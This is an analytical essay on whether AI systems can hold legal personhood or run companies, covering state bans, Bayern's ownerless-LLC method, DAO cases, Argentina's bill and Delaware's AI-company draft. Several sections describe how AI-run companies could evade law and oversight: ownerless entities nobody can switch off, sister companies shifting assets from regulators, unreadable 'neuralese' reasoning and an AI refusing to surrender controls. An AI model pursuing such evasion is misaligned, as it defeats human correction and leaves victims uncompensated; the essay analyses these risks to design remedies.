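By September 2026, four US states had banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026, according to Alexander and Caviola (2026). The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that Tennessee's bill became law in April, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. Legislators have introduced similar bills in eight other states, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2.

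Utah's law has the clearest wording. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants, the weather and nonhuman animals. The law defines personhood to include the rights of companies as well as those of human beings, so Utah could not give an AI system even a company's status. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, sued in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away courts' power to interpret the law.

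The lawmakers' motives varied. Idaho's debate was mostly about animal rights and environmentalism. The sponsor of Ohio's bill told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be a human. Tennessee's sponsors mentioned robot chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

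Alexander and Caviola consider the bans premature. AI systems had no rights before the bans, which mainly stop judges from recognising any later. Some scholars think that limited legal status could make advanced AI systems easier to hold to account or give them reasons to obey the law, and a ban rules this out before anyone has tested it. Several of the newer bills also declare that AI systems are not conscious, a question that scientists still dispute and a legislature cannot settle. Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower laws against particular dangers, such as AI systems voting or marrying. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds that a ban does little for child safety, one of its supporters' aims, because a child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status.

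Brakel welcomes the bans because they keep companies responsible for what they build. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

The case for waiting is stronger against the declarations about consciousness than against the bans themselves. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and elected lawmakers are arguably better placed than a single judge to decide whether to create a new kind of person. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the bans' effect when it describes the question as permanently closed. The bans may also not cover the plant operator at all, because the legal person there is the company, regardless of who or what makes its decisions.

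## Can an AI system run or own a company?

In practice, an AI system can make all of a company's decisions, as long as a person or another company owns the company. Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be human, and British law requires at least one human director. Those directors may approve whatever an AI system recommends, so a person can be accountable for decisions that the system made. A limited liability company (LLC) needs no board, and its owners, called members, can write almost any rules for running it. Members can normally lose only what they invested, however large the company's debts.

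Owning a company is harder for an AI system than running one, because shares are property and no AI system can hold property. But a company can own other companies, so an AI system that controls a holding company also controls its subsidiaries. A human normally owns the company at the top of the chain and can sell the business, close it or replace the software. Some legal scholars have looked for a way to set up a company with no human owner.

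### The company with no owners

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, published the best-known method in 2014 and developed it in later articles. It has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She gives the company the program, the computers and the money it needs.
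4. She withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The program is still only the company's property, but the agreement requires the company to follow the program's decisions, and nobody is left who can change the agreement. Software could therefore get most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any legislature voting to grant it.

The first three steps raise few difficulties in American law. Anyone can form an LLC for a small fee. Under Delaware's LLC Act, courts are to give the greatest possible effect to what the members agree, and an agreement to follow a program's output isn't very different from an agreement to follow a consultant's advice. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a member can withdraw at any time. Delaware lets her withdraw only when the agreement allows it, but she can include that right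 when she writes the agreement.

Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, which means that it must pay its debts, distribute what is left and close. In Delaware, it dissolves when its last member leaves, unless someone else joins within 90 days or another period that the agreement sets. On a plain reading, Bayern's company would dissolve about three months after its last member leaves.

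Bayern's answer relies on the uniform act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The 90-day rule is not on the list, so he concludes that the founder can cancel it in step 2, before she leaves. For states that reject this reading, he has a second design in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so each company always has an owner but neither has a human owner.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected Bayern's reading as contrary to the statutes' purpose. A grace period gives a sound business time to find a new owner, so that it need not close when its only owner dies or leaves. A court that read the statute as a whole would be unlikely to let a founder use the same provision to leave a company permanently without owners. The agreement is also supposed to be among the members, and once there are none,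 it is unclear who could enforce it if a hacker replaced the program.

Scherer's objection is especially strong in Delaware, where the statute allows extra time only for someone to join. An agreement that set the period at a thousand years would comply with the statute's wording but defeat its purpose. The uniform act's wording is more favorable to Bayern's argument. No court appears to have ruled on the kind of company Bayern describes, but a judge would have good reason to side with Scherer if the company had left many creditors unpaid.

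Even if Scherer is right about the law, such a company might survive for a long time. Delaware's public register does not list an LLC's members, so it would not show that the founder had withdrawn. A legally dissolved company can keep trading until someone complains to a court.

The ownerless plant operator ended up in a similar position by accident, when the last person with the access keys died. Her executor could normally become a member or name one, and a court could appoint a receiver to take charge of the company's property. Several people could therefore gain the legal right to take over, but none of them could make the AI system give up the controls.

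### Keep such companies out, or let them in?

Lynn LoPucki, an American scholar of bankruptcy and company law, built on Bayern's work in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that existing law allows companies controlled by software and that U.S. states are badly placed to prevent them. States compete for the fees that companies pay to register. If one state starts asking who controls each company, founders can register in another. LoPucki expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no person to arrest is an advantage.

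Both parts of his argument about the states have held up fairly well. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. Congress did pass a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

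In their 2023 *Science* article, *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay started from the same loophole but reached almost the opposite view. They predicted a legal system with more than one "species" of participant, in which AI systems act through companies that no human directs. They thought that putting AI systems inside legal entities could make the systems behave better. Victims would have an entity to sue, and developers would have a reason to train AI agents to follow the law and to build other agents that check whether they do.

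The argument is more convincing for a company with assets and a known address than for one that only serves to conceal a program. If the company has no assets, a lawsuit gives the victim little, and the victim may be unable to recover anything from the person who chose to leave it that way. LoPucki's position is closer to that of Gervais and Nay than their conclusions suggest, because a legal entity makes an AI system easier to govern only if somebody checks who is behind the entity and whether it can pay.

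*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a compromise called the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It is meant to solve two problems of identity: tracing an AI system's act to a human, and telling AI systems apart when they are so easy to copy. Having a human owner solves the first. For the second, the idea is that AI systems would organise themselves into stable units around the property that each A-corp holds. If ten copies of a program share one company's bank account, for example, a supplier can deal with the company without knowing which copy placed the order.

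### How courts treat DAOs

Courts have not yet heard a case about a company like Bayern's, but they have dealt with similar entities called decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Computer programs run a DAO, and people who hold its tokens usually vote on changes to those programs. Many founders never registered their DAOs as companies, and some hoped this would leave regulators with nobody to pursue.

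The Ooki DAO's founders first ran their trading software through an ordinary LLC, then handed control to token holders in 2021 and told them the change would protect the project from regulators. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for offering illegal leveraged trades. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California later ordered the agency to also serve the two founders in their role as token holders, and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, the category that covers many clubs. Nobody appeared in court on the DAO's behalf. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to take down its website.

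*Samuels v. Lido DAO* also put investors at risk of liability. Lido pools cryptocurrency so that its users can earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms that held large amounts of them. In November 2024 another federal judge in California held that Samuels had described a general partnership, in which every partner can be liable for all the debts. The judge let the case proceed against three of the firms because Samuels alleged that they had helped run Lido, but dismissed the claims against the fourth, which Samuels had accused of little more than investing. The ruling did not decide who should win the case.

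In both cases the judge found a group of people behind the software. That approach works poorly when there is no group. A partnership needs at least two persons carrying on a business together, and an association needs members. If the AI system in the ownerless plant operator example had no company and traded through a cryptocurrency wallet, neither category would fit. A court would more likely treat the machines and the money as property without an owner.

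### What DAO laws allow

A DAO can avoid the partnership problem by registering in a place that has passed a law for DAOs. Quinn notes that several American states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but that Delaware's plan is unusual because it would let AI agents be managers.

Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO become a type of LLC, and as first passed it even allowed an "algorithmically managed" one. But the DAO's programs had to be updatable, which is the more important condition here because it excludes a program that nobody can alter. The DAO would also dissolve if it went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. In 2024 Wyoming added a non-profit form for DAOs with at least 100 members, which suits a large online community but not a plant run by a single AI system.

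In 2022, the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that earns money by registering foreign ships and companies, passed its own law allowing a DAO to register as an LLC and let software manage it. People with a large share of the votes must identify themselves. Under both laws, the members, not the software, own the DAO and are protected from its debts.

### Argentina's bill

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. Most of it concerns ordinary companies. According to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would let owners write most of a company's rules themselves, form companies with electronic signatures, and settle disputes through arbitration or under foreign law. It would also abolish several old kinds of partnership.

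The bill would let a company do business entirely through AI agents or other autonomous programs, with no employees, if it put the word "Automated" in its name. It would also create a form called the Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company (DAO), with rules for using blockchains and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). Eight of the bill's articles deal with this form.

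Before the bill was ready, a ministry told the newspaper El Cronista that it would include a chapter allowing "artificial intelligence companies", which the newspaper discussed as companies without humans. El Cronista pointed out that existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons, either human beings or other companies represented by humans. The bill is less radical than this description implies. An Automated company would still have owners, who could presumably sell it or replace its software. It would have no staff, but many holding companies already have no employees.

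The bill would also allow single-member companies of every type and let them own other single-member companies, which Argentine law now forbids. This less conspicuous change might matter more, because there could then be several companies between an AI system and the nearest human. Bayern's circle of two companies would still be difficult to build unless the bill also dropped Argentina's current rule voiding companies formed through shares in each other.

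The bill would also bar the public registries and enforcement authorities that oversee these companies from issuing decisions that restrict the new rules or add conditions to them. If a registry suspected that an Automated company's listed owner was fictitious, it might have to wait for a court or Congress to act. This is an odd choice for an untested form of company, although businesses that have struggled with Argentine registries may welcome it.

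Legislators can keep a person answerable for such a company in several ways. They can require it to have a human legal representative whom a court can summon, or a compliance officer whom regulators can question. Unlimited liability for the promoter, the person who sets the company up, goes much further, because she could lose her house over a contract she never saw. It would deter people from setting up an AI-run company and walking away, but it would also remove limited liability, which is much of the reason for forming a company.

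The historian Yuval Noah Harari described the political danger two years before the bill. In *Nexus* (2024), he imagined an AI system that becomes a legal person in the United States, grows rich and gives money to politicians who promise AI systems more rights. The human owners of an Automated company could stop this by taking the profits out or changing the software. They might not bother if the company were making them rich too, so human ownership alone does not remove the danger.

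A second Argentine text, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and its listed subjects include the identification of companies' real owners.

### Delaware's draft

In July 2025, Delaware announced an AI sandbox, a programme in which regulators relax some rules for supervised tests (Delaware News, 2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance. The subcommittee's work led to a draft dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), which would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

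An AIC's manager is an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The draft counts the agent as a "person" only where it refers to the manager, and gives it no property of its own. The agent runs the business, can sign contracts for the company and must keep a signed record of its every action. A court would presume that the agent knows whatever it could work out from its training, and that it intended any consequence a sensible human would have foreseen.

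The AI system would have less freedom in court, because under the draft only the company's owner can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. If a fuel supplier cheated the plant operator, the operator's AI system could prepare the case but would have to ask the owner to bring it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, described a broader role when he told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might do almost anything a business does, including filing and defending lawsuits.

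#### Who can own an AIC

Each AIC has exactly one member. The company-law half of the draft would allow that member to be a human or a Delaware company, but only a Delaware entity can apply to the sandbox, and the draft does not count individuals as entities. Every AIC in the trial would therefore belong to another company, which must name a human contact for the authorities.

The draft addresses Bayern's loophole. An AIC without a member dissolves at once, and its operating agreement cannot change this rule. One AIC also cannot be a member of another, which rules out the simplest version of his circular ownership structure. A less direct version might still work. For example, an ordinary Delaware LLC could own an AIC, and the LLC's human owner could then transfer the LLC to the AIC, so that each company owned the other. The ban would not apply because the AIC's owner is an ordinary LLC,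 and nothing in the draft restricts who may own that LLC. Officials could refuse or end such an arrangement under their general powers, but it would be simpler to add a sentence requiring a human at the top of the ownership chain.

#### The capital test

The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and must add more whenever it falls short. The company has to be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does and pay its debts on time. It must also pass two numerical tests:

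$$A > L + M \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \geq M$$

Here $A$ is the company's total assets, $L$ is its liabilities, including ones that may never fall due, $C$ is its cash and similar holdings, and $M$ is a minimum that the Secretary of State sets.

Suppose the plant operator has assets of $600 million, debts of $450 million and a required minimum of $50 million, which it holds entirely in cash. It passes because its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum, which total $500 million. Then a blackout leads to lawsuits that may cost $120 million. Liabilities rise to $570 million, so the company needs more than $620 million in assets, and the member must provide more than $20 million.

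This duty matters because the draft otherwise protects the member well. The member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owns the AIC. As long as the AIC has enough capital, a victim also cannot argue that the AIC was simply the member's tool or agent. The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Zeberkiewicz compared the protection to that of any LLC. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, found it too generous and poorly justified.

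Baker's criticism may be too harsh on one point. Creditors could themselves enforce the member's duty to add capital, which creditors of an ordinary LLC usually cannot do. Taken literally, this might force the member to pay for most of a disaster after all. But the draft also rules out the member's liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to decide how to reconcile the two rules. The member's owners are also protected because the member is itself a company, so if it went bankrupt, they would normally lose only what they had invested in it. It helps that applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but the draft's definition of "adequately capitalised" was written for AICs.

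#### The trial and the off switch

The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company could test for up to 24 months. The law would expire three years after enactment unless legislators extended it. A ten-member voting committee, chaired by the Secretary of State and including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would approve applications. The committee could excuse a company from particular state rules if the agency in charge of each rule agreed. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

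An AIC could test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. Individuals are not entities, so an AIC apparently could not sell to members of the public during the trial. The plant operator could sell electricity to a utility or the city government but not directly to households. A shop like Andon Market would not qualify. The restriction may be unintentional, but it would greatly reduce the number of people a failed test could hurt.

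The applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the test ends or officials revoke permission, and it must describe its emergency measures. The committee would judge whether the plan was good enough, but the draft does not require anyone to switch the agent off as a demonstration. This hardly matters for a software company but matters a good deal for a power station, because the owner would have to run the business itself until it appointed a new AI agent, which it would have 30 days to do. An owner that had dismissed its engineers could satisfy the oath and still be unable to keep supplying electricity once the agent was off.

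#### Courts and secrecy

Officials would have wide powers over AICs, and outsiders would have few ways to challenge how officials used them. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved on reasonable suspicion that it was breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The company could appeal only to the committee, and nobody could appeal against the committee's decision to admit a company. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, would still hear cases about an AIC's transactions. It could also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General, but not at the request of people living next to the plant.

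Records that companies send to the officials would be exempt from public records requests. The committee could share the records with other agencies. It would have to publish a final report, but could wait up to six months after the last test. If the plant operator told the state about a near-blackout, the city might learn of it only if officials chose to pass it on.

Delaware's case for accepting these risks is that AI agents will do business anyway. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued in *Fortune* that the activity would otherwise move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court could reach. Nay, whose *Science* article had proposed legal entities for AI systems, runs the company Norm Ai. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that approves AICs, and has said that fees from a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's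 revenues.

The argument for moving first is somewhat persuasive, since a state can learn little about AI-run companies by forbidding them, but it is a weaker justification for secrecy. The firms most likely to hide on anonymous networks are the least likely to apply for a supervised test, so the sandbox would mainly attract companies already willing to follow rules.

### The inquiry in Congress

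On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan. He wanted to know what safety assessments the state had made and how involved industry had been. In the title of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, he gave "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency" as his concerns. TechSpot reported that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

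The inquiry does not stop Delaware from going ahead, though it could make legislators more cautious. The draft needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would create new taxes and fees. On 19 November Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee that worked on it, had already said that legislators would not consider it until 2027.

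### Which plant operator could exist?

| | Argentina's bill | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reported status | Sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 | Not introduced by 19 November 2026; expected in 2027 |
| Kind of change | General reform of company law | Supervised trial of 30 months |
| The AI system's role | Does the company's business without employees | Manages the company |
| Owners | One is enough, and it can be another single-member company | Exactly one Delaware entity, which cannot be an AIC |
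| Required name | "Automated" | "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC" |
| Officials' powers | Registries cannot add conditions | A committee can refuse, add conditions or revoke |
| Supervised plant operator | Yes | Yes, if the committee approves and the customers are organisations |
| Ownerless plant operator | Probably not | No, because it would dissolve |
| Defiant plant operator | No | No, and officials could order it dissolved |

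Argentina's bill and Delaware's draft would both allow the supervised plant operator, which could probably operate today as an ordinary company whose board follows its AI system's advice. The bill would let it operate without employees, and the draft would give it an officially recognised AI manager. The ownerless version could not lawfully continue for long under either text. The two differ more in how soon anyone would notice that an owner had disappeared. Delaware would expect regular reports from a named person, whereas an Argentine registry might have little power to demand anything beyond what the new law required.

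A reporter for Spotlight Delaware put a very similar example to Zeberkiewicz, asking whether an AIC could take over a business as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", then added that he didn't believe a company would do it. The only line of business the draft excludes is banking, but any nuclear plant would still need a federal licence, which Delaware cannot waive.

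## Can a company run by an AI system be held to account?

A court can hold an AI-run company to account in much the same way as any other company, as long as the company has money and cannot easily move it. Because the company is a legal person, victims can sue it and regulators can fine it, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. But the law also relies on threatening the people in charge, which does little when software is in charge.

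### How the law disciplines a company

A company that causes harm may have to pay damages to its victims and a fine to the state, whether or not anyone feels guilty. *How to Count AIs*, which proposed the A-corp, argues that an AI agent has a reason to avoid such losses whatever its goals are, because it needs money and computing power to pursue them. In an online simulation that accompanies the paper, language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. The simulated models have nothing real to lose, so this is weak evidence of how an AI would run a company with real assets, such as a power station.

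*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that a state can also dissolve an AI-run company like any other. Dissolution may destroy years of work for human owners, but it is a milder penalty for an AI system that can carry on through another company, using a copy of the same software.

Prison loses more force than any other penalty when an AI system runs the company. A manager who would gain from a crime may refuse to commit it because she could go to prison, and her employer can't serve the sentence for her. This threat is weaker than it sounds, since only one senior American banker went to prison over the 2008 financial crisis. Prosecutors could still charge a person who told an AI system to break the law. But if the system came up with the crime by itself, there may be no human offender. *How to Count AIs* compares this to a legal system in which only Walmart is liable when one of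 its employees goes on a murderous rampage.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can gain $1 million by breaking a safety rule. Doing so causes $10 million of harm, and the authorities catch 80 per cent of violations. A company they catch must pay for all the harm, but it cannot pay more than it has. Its expected payment is:

$$p \times \min(H, A)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the authorities catch the company, $H$ is the harm and $A$ is the money a court can reach. A company with at least $10 million expects to pay $8 million, so it obeys, but one with $0.5 million expects to lose only $0.4 million and has no financial reason to obey. Economists call the second company judgment-proof.

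The result for the poorer company depends on what happens to the $1 million it gains.

| Company | Money a court can reach | Expected payment | Average result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds at least $10 million | At least $10 million | $8 million | Loses $7 million |
| Holds $0.5 million and passes the gain to its owner or a sister company | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | Gains $0.6 million |
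| Holds $0.5 million and keeps the gain | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | Loses $0.2 million |

The violation is therefore profitable for a company with few assets only if it also moves the gain before a court can reach it. A company that does so would need at least $1.25 million of its own money at risk for obeying to be the better choice.

The threat of prison could change the result in the second row. Suppose a human manager owns the company, and breaking the rule carries a 10 per cent chance of prison. Her expected profit from breaking it is $0.6 million, so she will obey if she values staying out of prison at more than $6 million. An AI system making the same calculation has no risk of prison to include.

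The plant operator belongs in the first row. In the earlier example, its assets exceeded its debts by $150 million, so it could pay for the harm and would have good reason to avoid it.

### Machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, warn that AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, could exploit these weaknesses on a large scale. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes Hoel and Aguirre's main scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one, the group files simultaneous court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister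 companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

*Human Indignity* (2018) imagined a "suicidal corporation" that would carry out an illegal task for another company and then cease to exist. Nobody appears to have seen an AI-run company do this, but people have done something similar without AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs tried to make the owner pay personally. The state's highest court held that dividing the fleet did not by itself make him liable.

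*How to Count AIs* uses a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why punishing one company in such a group may achieve nothing. If both twins are happy as long as either gets her way, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. A court would have to punish them together. If the twins care nothing for each other, the court has to work out which of them committed the crime. A judge dealing with sister M-corps would therefore need to know whether their AI systems share a goal, which no company register records.

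Creditors can already recover property that a debtor gave away to avoid paying them. But they usually have to sue for it, and an AI system could move money several more times before the first hearing. Cryptocurrency is much easier to move this way than the plant operator's turbines.

Mass litigation seems the least likely part of the scenario, at least in the United States. A company can appear in an American federal court only through a licensed lawyer, and judges can penalise lawyers who file baseless claims. Under Delaware's draft, only the owner could sue to enforce an AIC's rights. A group of M-corps might still overwhelm a small regulator with reasonable claims if AI systems made legal work cheap enough.

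Hoel and Aguirre also worry about evidence. Prosecutors often prove a company's guilt by showing what its employees intended. In an M-corp, the evidence of intent would be in logs of the AI system's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in what researchers call neuralese, formats that people find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people cannot read.

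Long logs may help prosecutors as well as hinder them. A human executive keeps no record of most of her thoughts, and investigators could use AI systems to search the logs. Intent also matters less in the cases most likely to arise from a power station, because someone suing for negligence does not have to prove intent, and neither do regulators enforcing many pollution laws.

### Splitting and shared failures

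Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to form, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and leave little money in each. The economic argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on observed AI-run companies. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract.

In the earlier example, a company with $20 million could pay for $10 million of harm, so it would not break the rule. If its owner divides it into 40 companies with $0.5 million each, any one of them could break the rule and expect to profit. The owner is no poorer, but the most a victim can collect has fallen from $10 million to $0.5 million. Zucca concludes that requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital loses its effect when companies are so easy to create.

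Companies that run on the same model could also fail together. Imagine 1,000 power stations, each with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that costs $10 million. If they all run on different software, an insurer can expect about one accident a year and cover the cost by charging each station about $10,000. Now suppose they all run on one model with a flaw that has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of showing up each year. The average yearly cost is the same, but when the flaw shows up, every station has an accident and the bill is $10 billion.

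A common type of capital rule could leave out this risk entirely. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years. Under that standard, an insurer of the 1,000 different stations would need to be able to pay about $40 million, enough for four accidents. An insurer of the identical stations would need nothing, because a disaster with a 0.1 per cent chance is rarer than the 0.5 per cent cut-off. Zucca warns that such rules can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures "almost entirely unrewarded".

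The model's developer is best placed to prevent a shared failure, but Zucca finds that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such a bank keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. To have the right incentive, an AI developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that its customers could not pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

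Ordinary software is known to fail on many machines at once. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Remedies

The ownerless plant operator is a useful test of the proposed remedies because it obeys the courts but has no human who can replace its AI system. Suppose a fire at its factory injures 200 people.

#### A responsible human

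Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. The ownerless plant operator could not comply, so the rule would mainly give a court a reason to close it. The rule would have done more good while the last person with the access keys was alive. For example, it could have required her to name a successor and prove every year that the successor could take over.

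Hoel and Aguirre admit that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. This is a familiar problem in company law. By one estimate, the 600 or so residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships in the 1990s. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for people to vouch for automated visitors to websites, suggests a partial answer when it argues that a person's word is worthless unless there is a limit on how many clients she can vouch for. A limit of five companies per person would have ended the business on Sark. It would not stop a figurehead from fronting for a single company, and sending her to prison would give the AI system no reason to behave better.

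#### Registration of AI agents

Hoel and Aguirre also back a national register that would give each AI agent something like a license plate, linked to a human supervisor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version that would register each AI system as an object tied to a legal person. Software would check the system's actions against machine-readable legal terms in real time, and whoever ran the scheme could revoke the system's authority.

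The legal person in the second version can be a company, so the ownerless plant operator could register its AI system under its own name. The injured people would then know whom to sue, but they still wouldn't know who could switch the system off. A register that required a human supervisor might still list the dead keyholder until someone checked. Registration would have more effect if banks and fuel suppliers refused to deal with unregistered agents, because the plant operator needs both.

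#### Capital and insurance

The plant operator has plenty to lose, so the threat of damages gives it a reason to prevent fires even without an owner. A minimum capital requirement would help keep enough money in the company for that threat to matter. But if a fire used up most of its money, there would be no owner to put in more.

Compulsory insurance is probably the most practical remedy for this version of the plant operator. An insurer could inspect the factory, charge more if it found a fire risk, and refuse to renew the policy if the AI system did not fix it. The law could forbid the factory to operate without insurance. None of this requires a human owner. Insurance would work much less well if hundreds of other plants ran on the same model, for the reasons Zucca gives.

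#### Developer liability and California's AB 316

Courts have so far been reluctant to let companies avoid responsibility for their AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha and colleagues note. A Munich court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Techdirt reported that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. In an American case over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character.AI argued that product-liability law did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025 a federal judge considering whether to dismiss the case did not accept this argument, according to Stanger and Schneier's *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026).

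Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame, and the victim still has to prove the rest of her case.

If the factory were in California, AB 316 would prevent both the plant operator and the developer of its AI system from blaming the system for the fire, but it would not ensure that either could pay damages. The injured people could collect from the plant operator because it has assets. If it had none, they would have to seek damages from the developer by showing that it was careless or had sold a defective product.

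The developer may still exist when the owner does not, which gives claimants a second party to pursue. This helps less if someone downloaded a free model and modified it heavily, because the developer can then blame the changes. Blycha and colleagues explain that lawyers also disagree about whether those who deploy AI agents should be strictly liable. A separate case in California tests developers' liability. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed incidents that included the Hugging Face breach.

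#### Law-following AI

All of these remedies are meant to make breaking the law unprofitable or impossible. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead proposed giving AI agents legal duties of their own without making them legal persons. Developers would design the agents to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. Such an agent would obey the safety rule in the earlier example even if breaking it paid $0.6 million.

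This remedy suits the ownerless plant operator unusually well because it works without anyone supervising the AI system. But it depends heavily on the training having worked. In the business tests described earlier, current models were inconsistent even about small matters such as whether to invent a date of birth. Laws also change, and the plant operator's AI system would have to find and interpret new ones by itself. If it misread a fire regulation, nobody could correct it except by going to court.

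An AI system owns nothing, so it could not compensate the victims of a fire even if the law imposed duties on it. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, two legal scholars in Singapore, argue that liability must ultimately fall on human beings or legal persons, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). Their view is compatible with law-following AI if the company pays whenever its AI system breaks a duty.

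### Is a named company easier to regulate?

Hoel and Aguirre treat AI-run companies mainly as a way to escape the law. *How to Count AIs* argues that many anonymous programs acting without a company would be worse, because a victim would have no one to name in a lawsuit and could not easily find any assets. Leibo and colleagues also see creating someone to sanction as one practical use of personhood.

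An A-corp would be easier to trace than an ordinary company. Its human owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on a public record. Every action would carry a digital certificate, so a bank could check that the A-corp had authorised a payment, and investigators could trace the authorisation later. The A-corp also could not escape liability by claiming that an agent had exceeded its authority.

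*How to Count AIs* would let the owners of A-corps keep limited liability, partly to encourage people to form them. It expects the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage owners from creating thousands. Zucca's assumption that new companies cost almost nothing seems closer to the truth, at least where there is no capital requirement. Forming a Delaware LLC and keeping it for a year costs about $400 in state fees, so dividing a business into 40 companies would cost about $16,000, far less than a single violation would earn in the earlier example.

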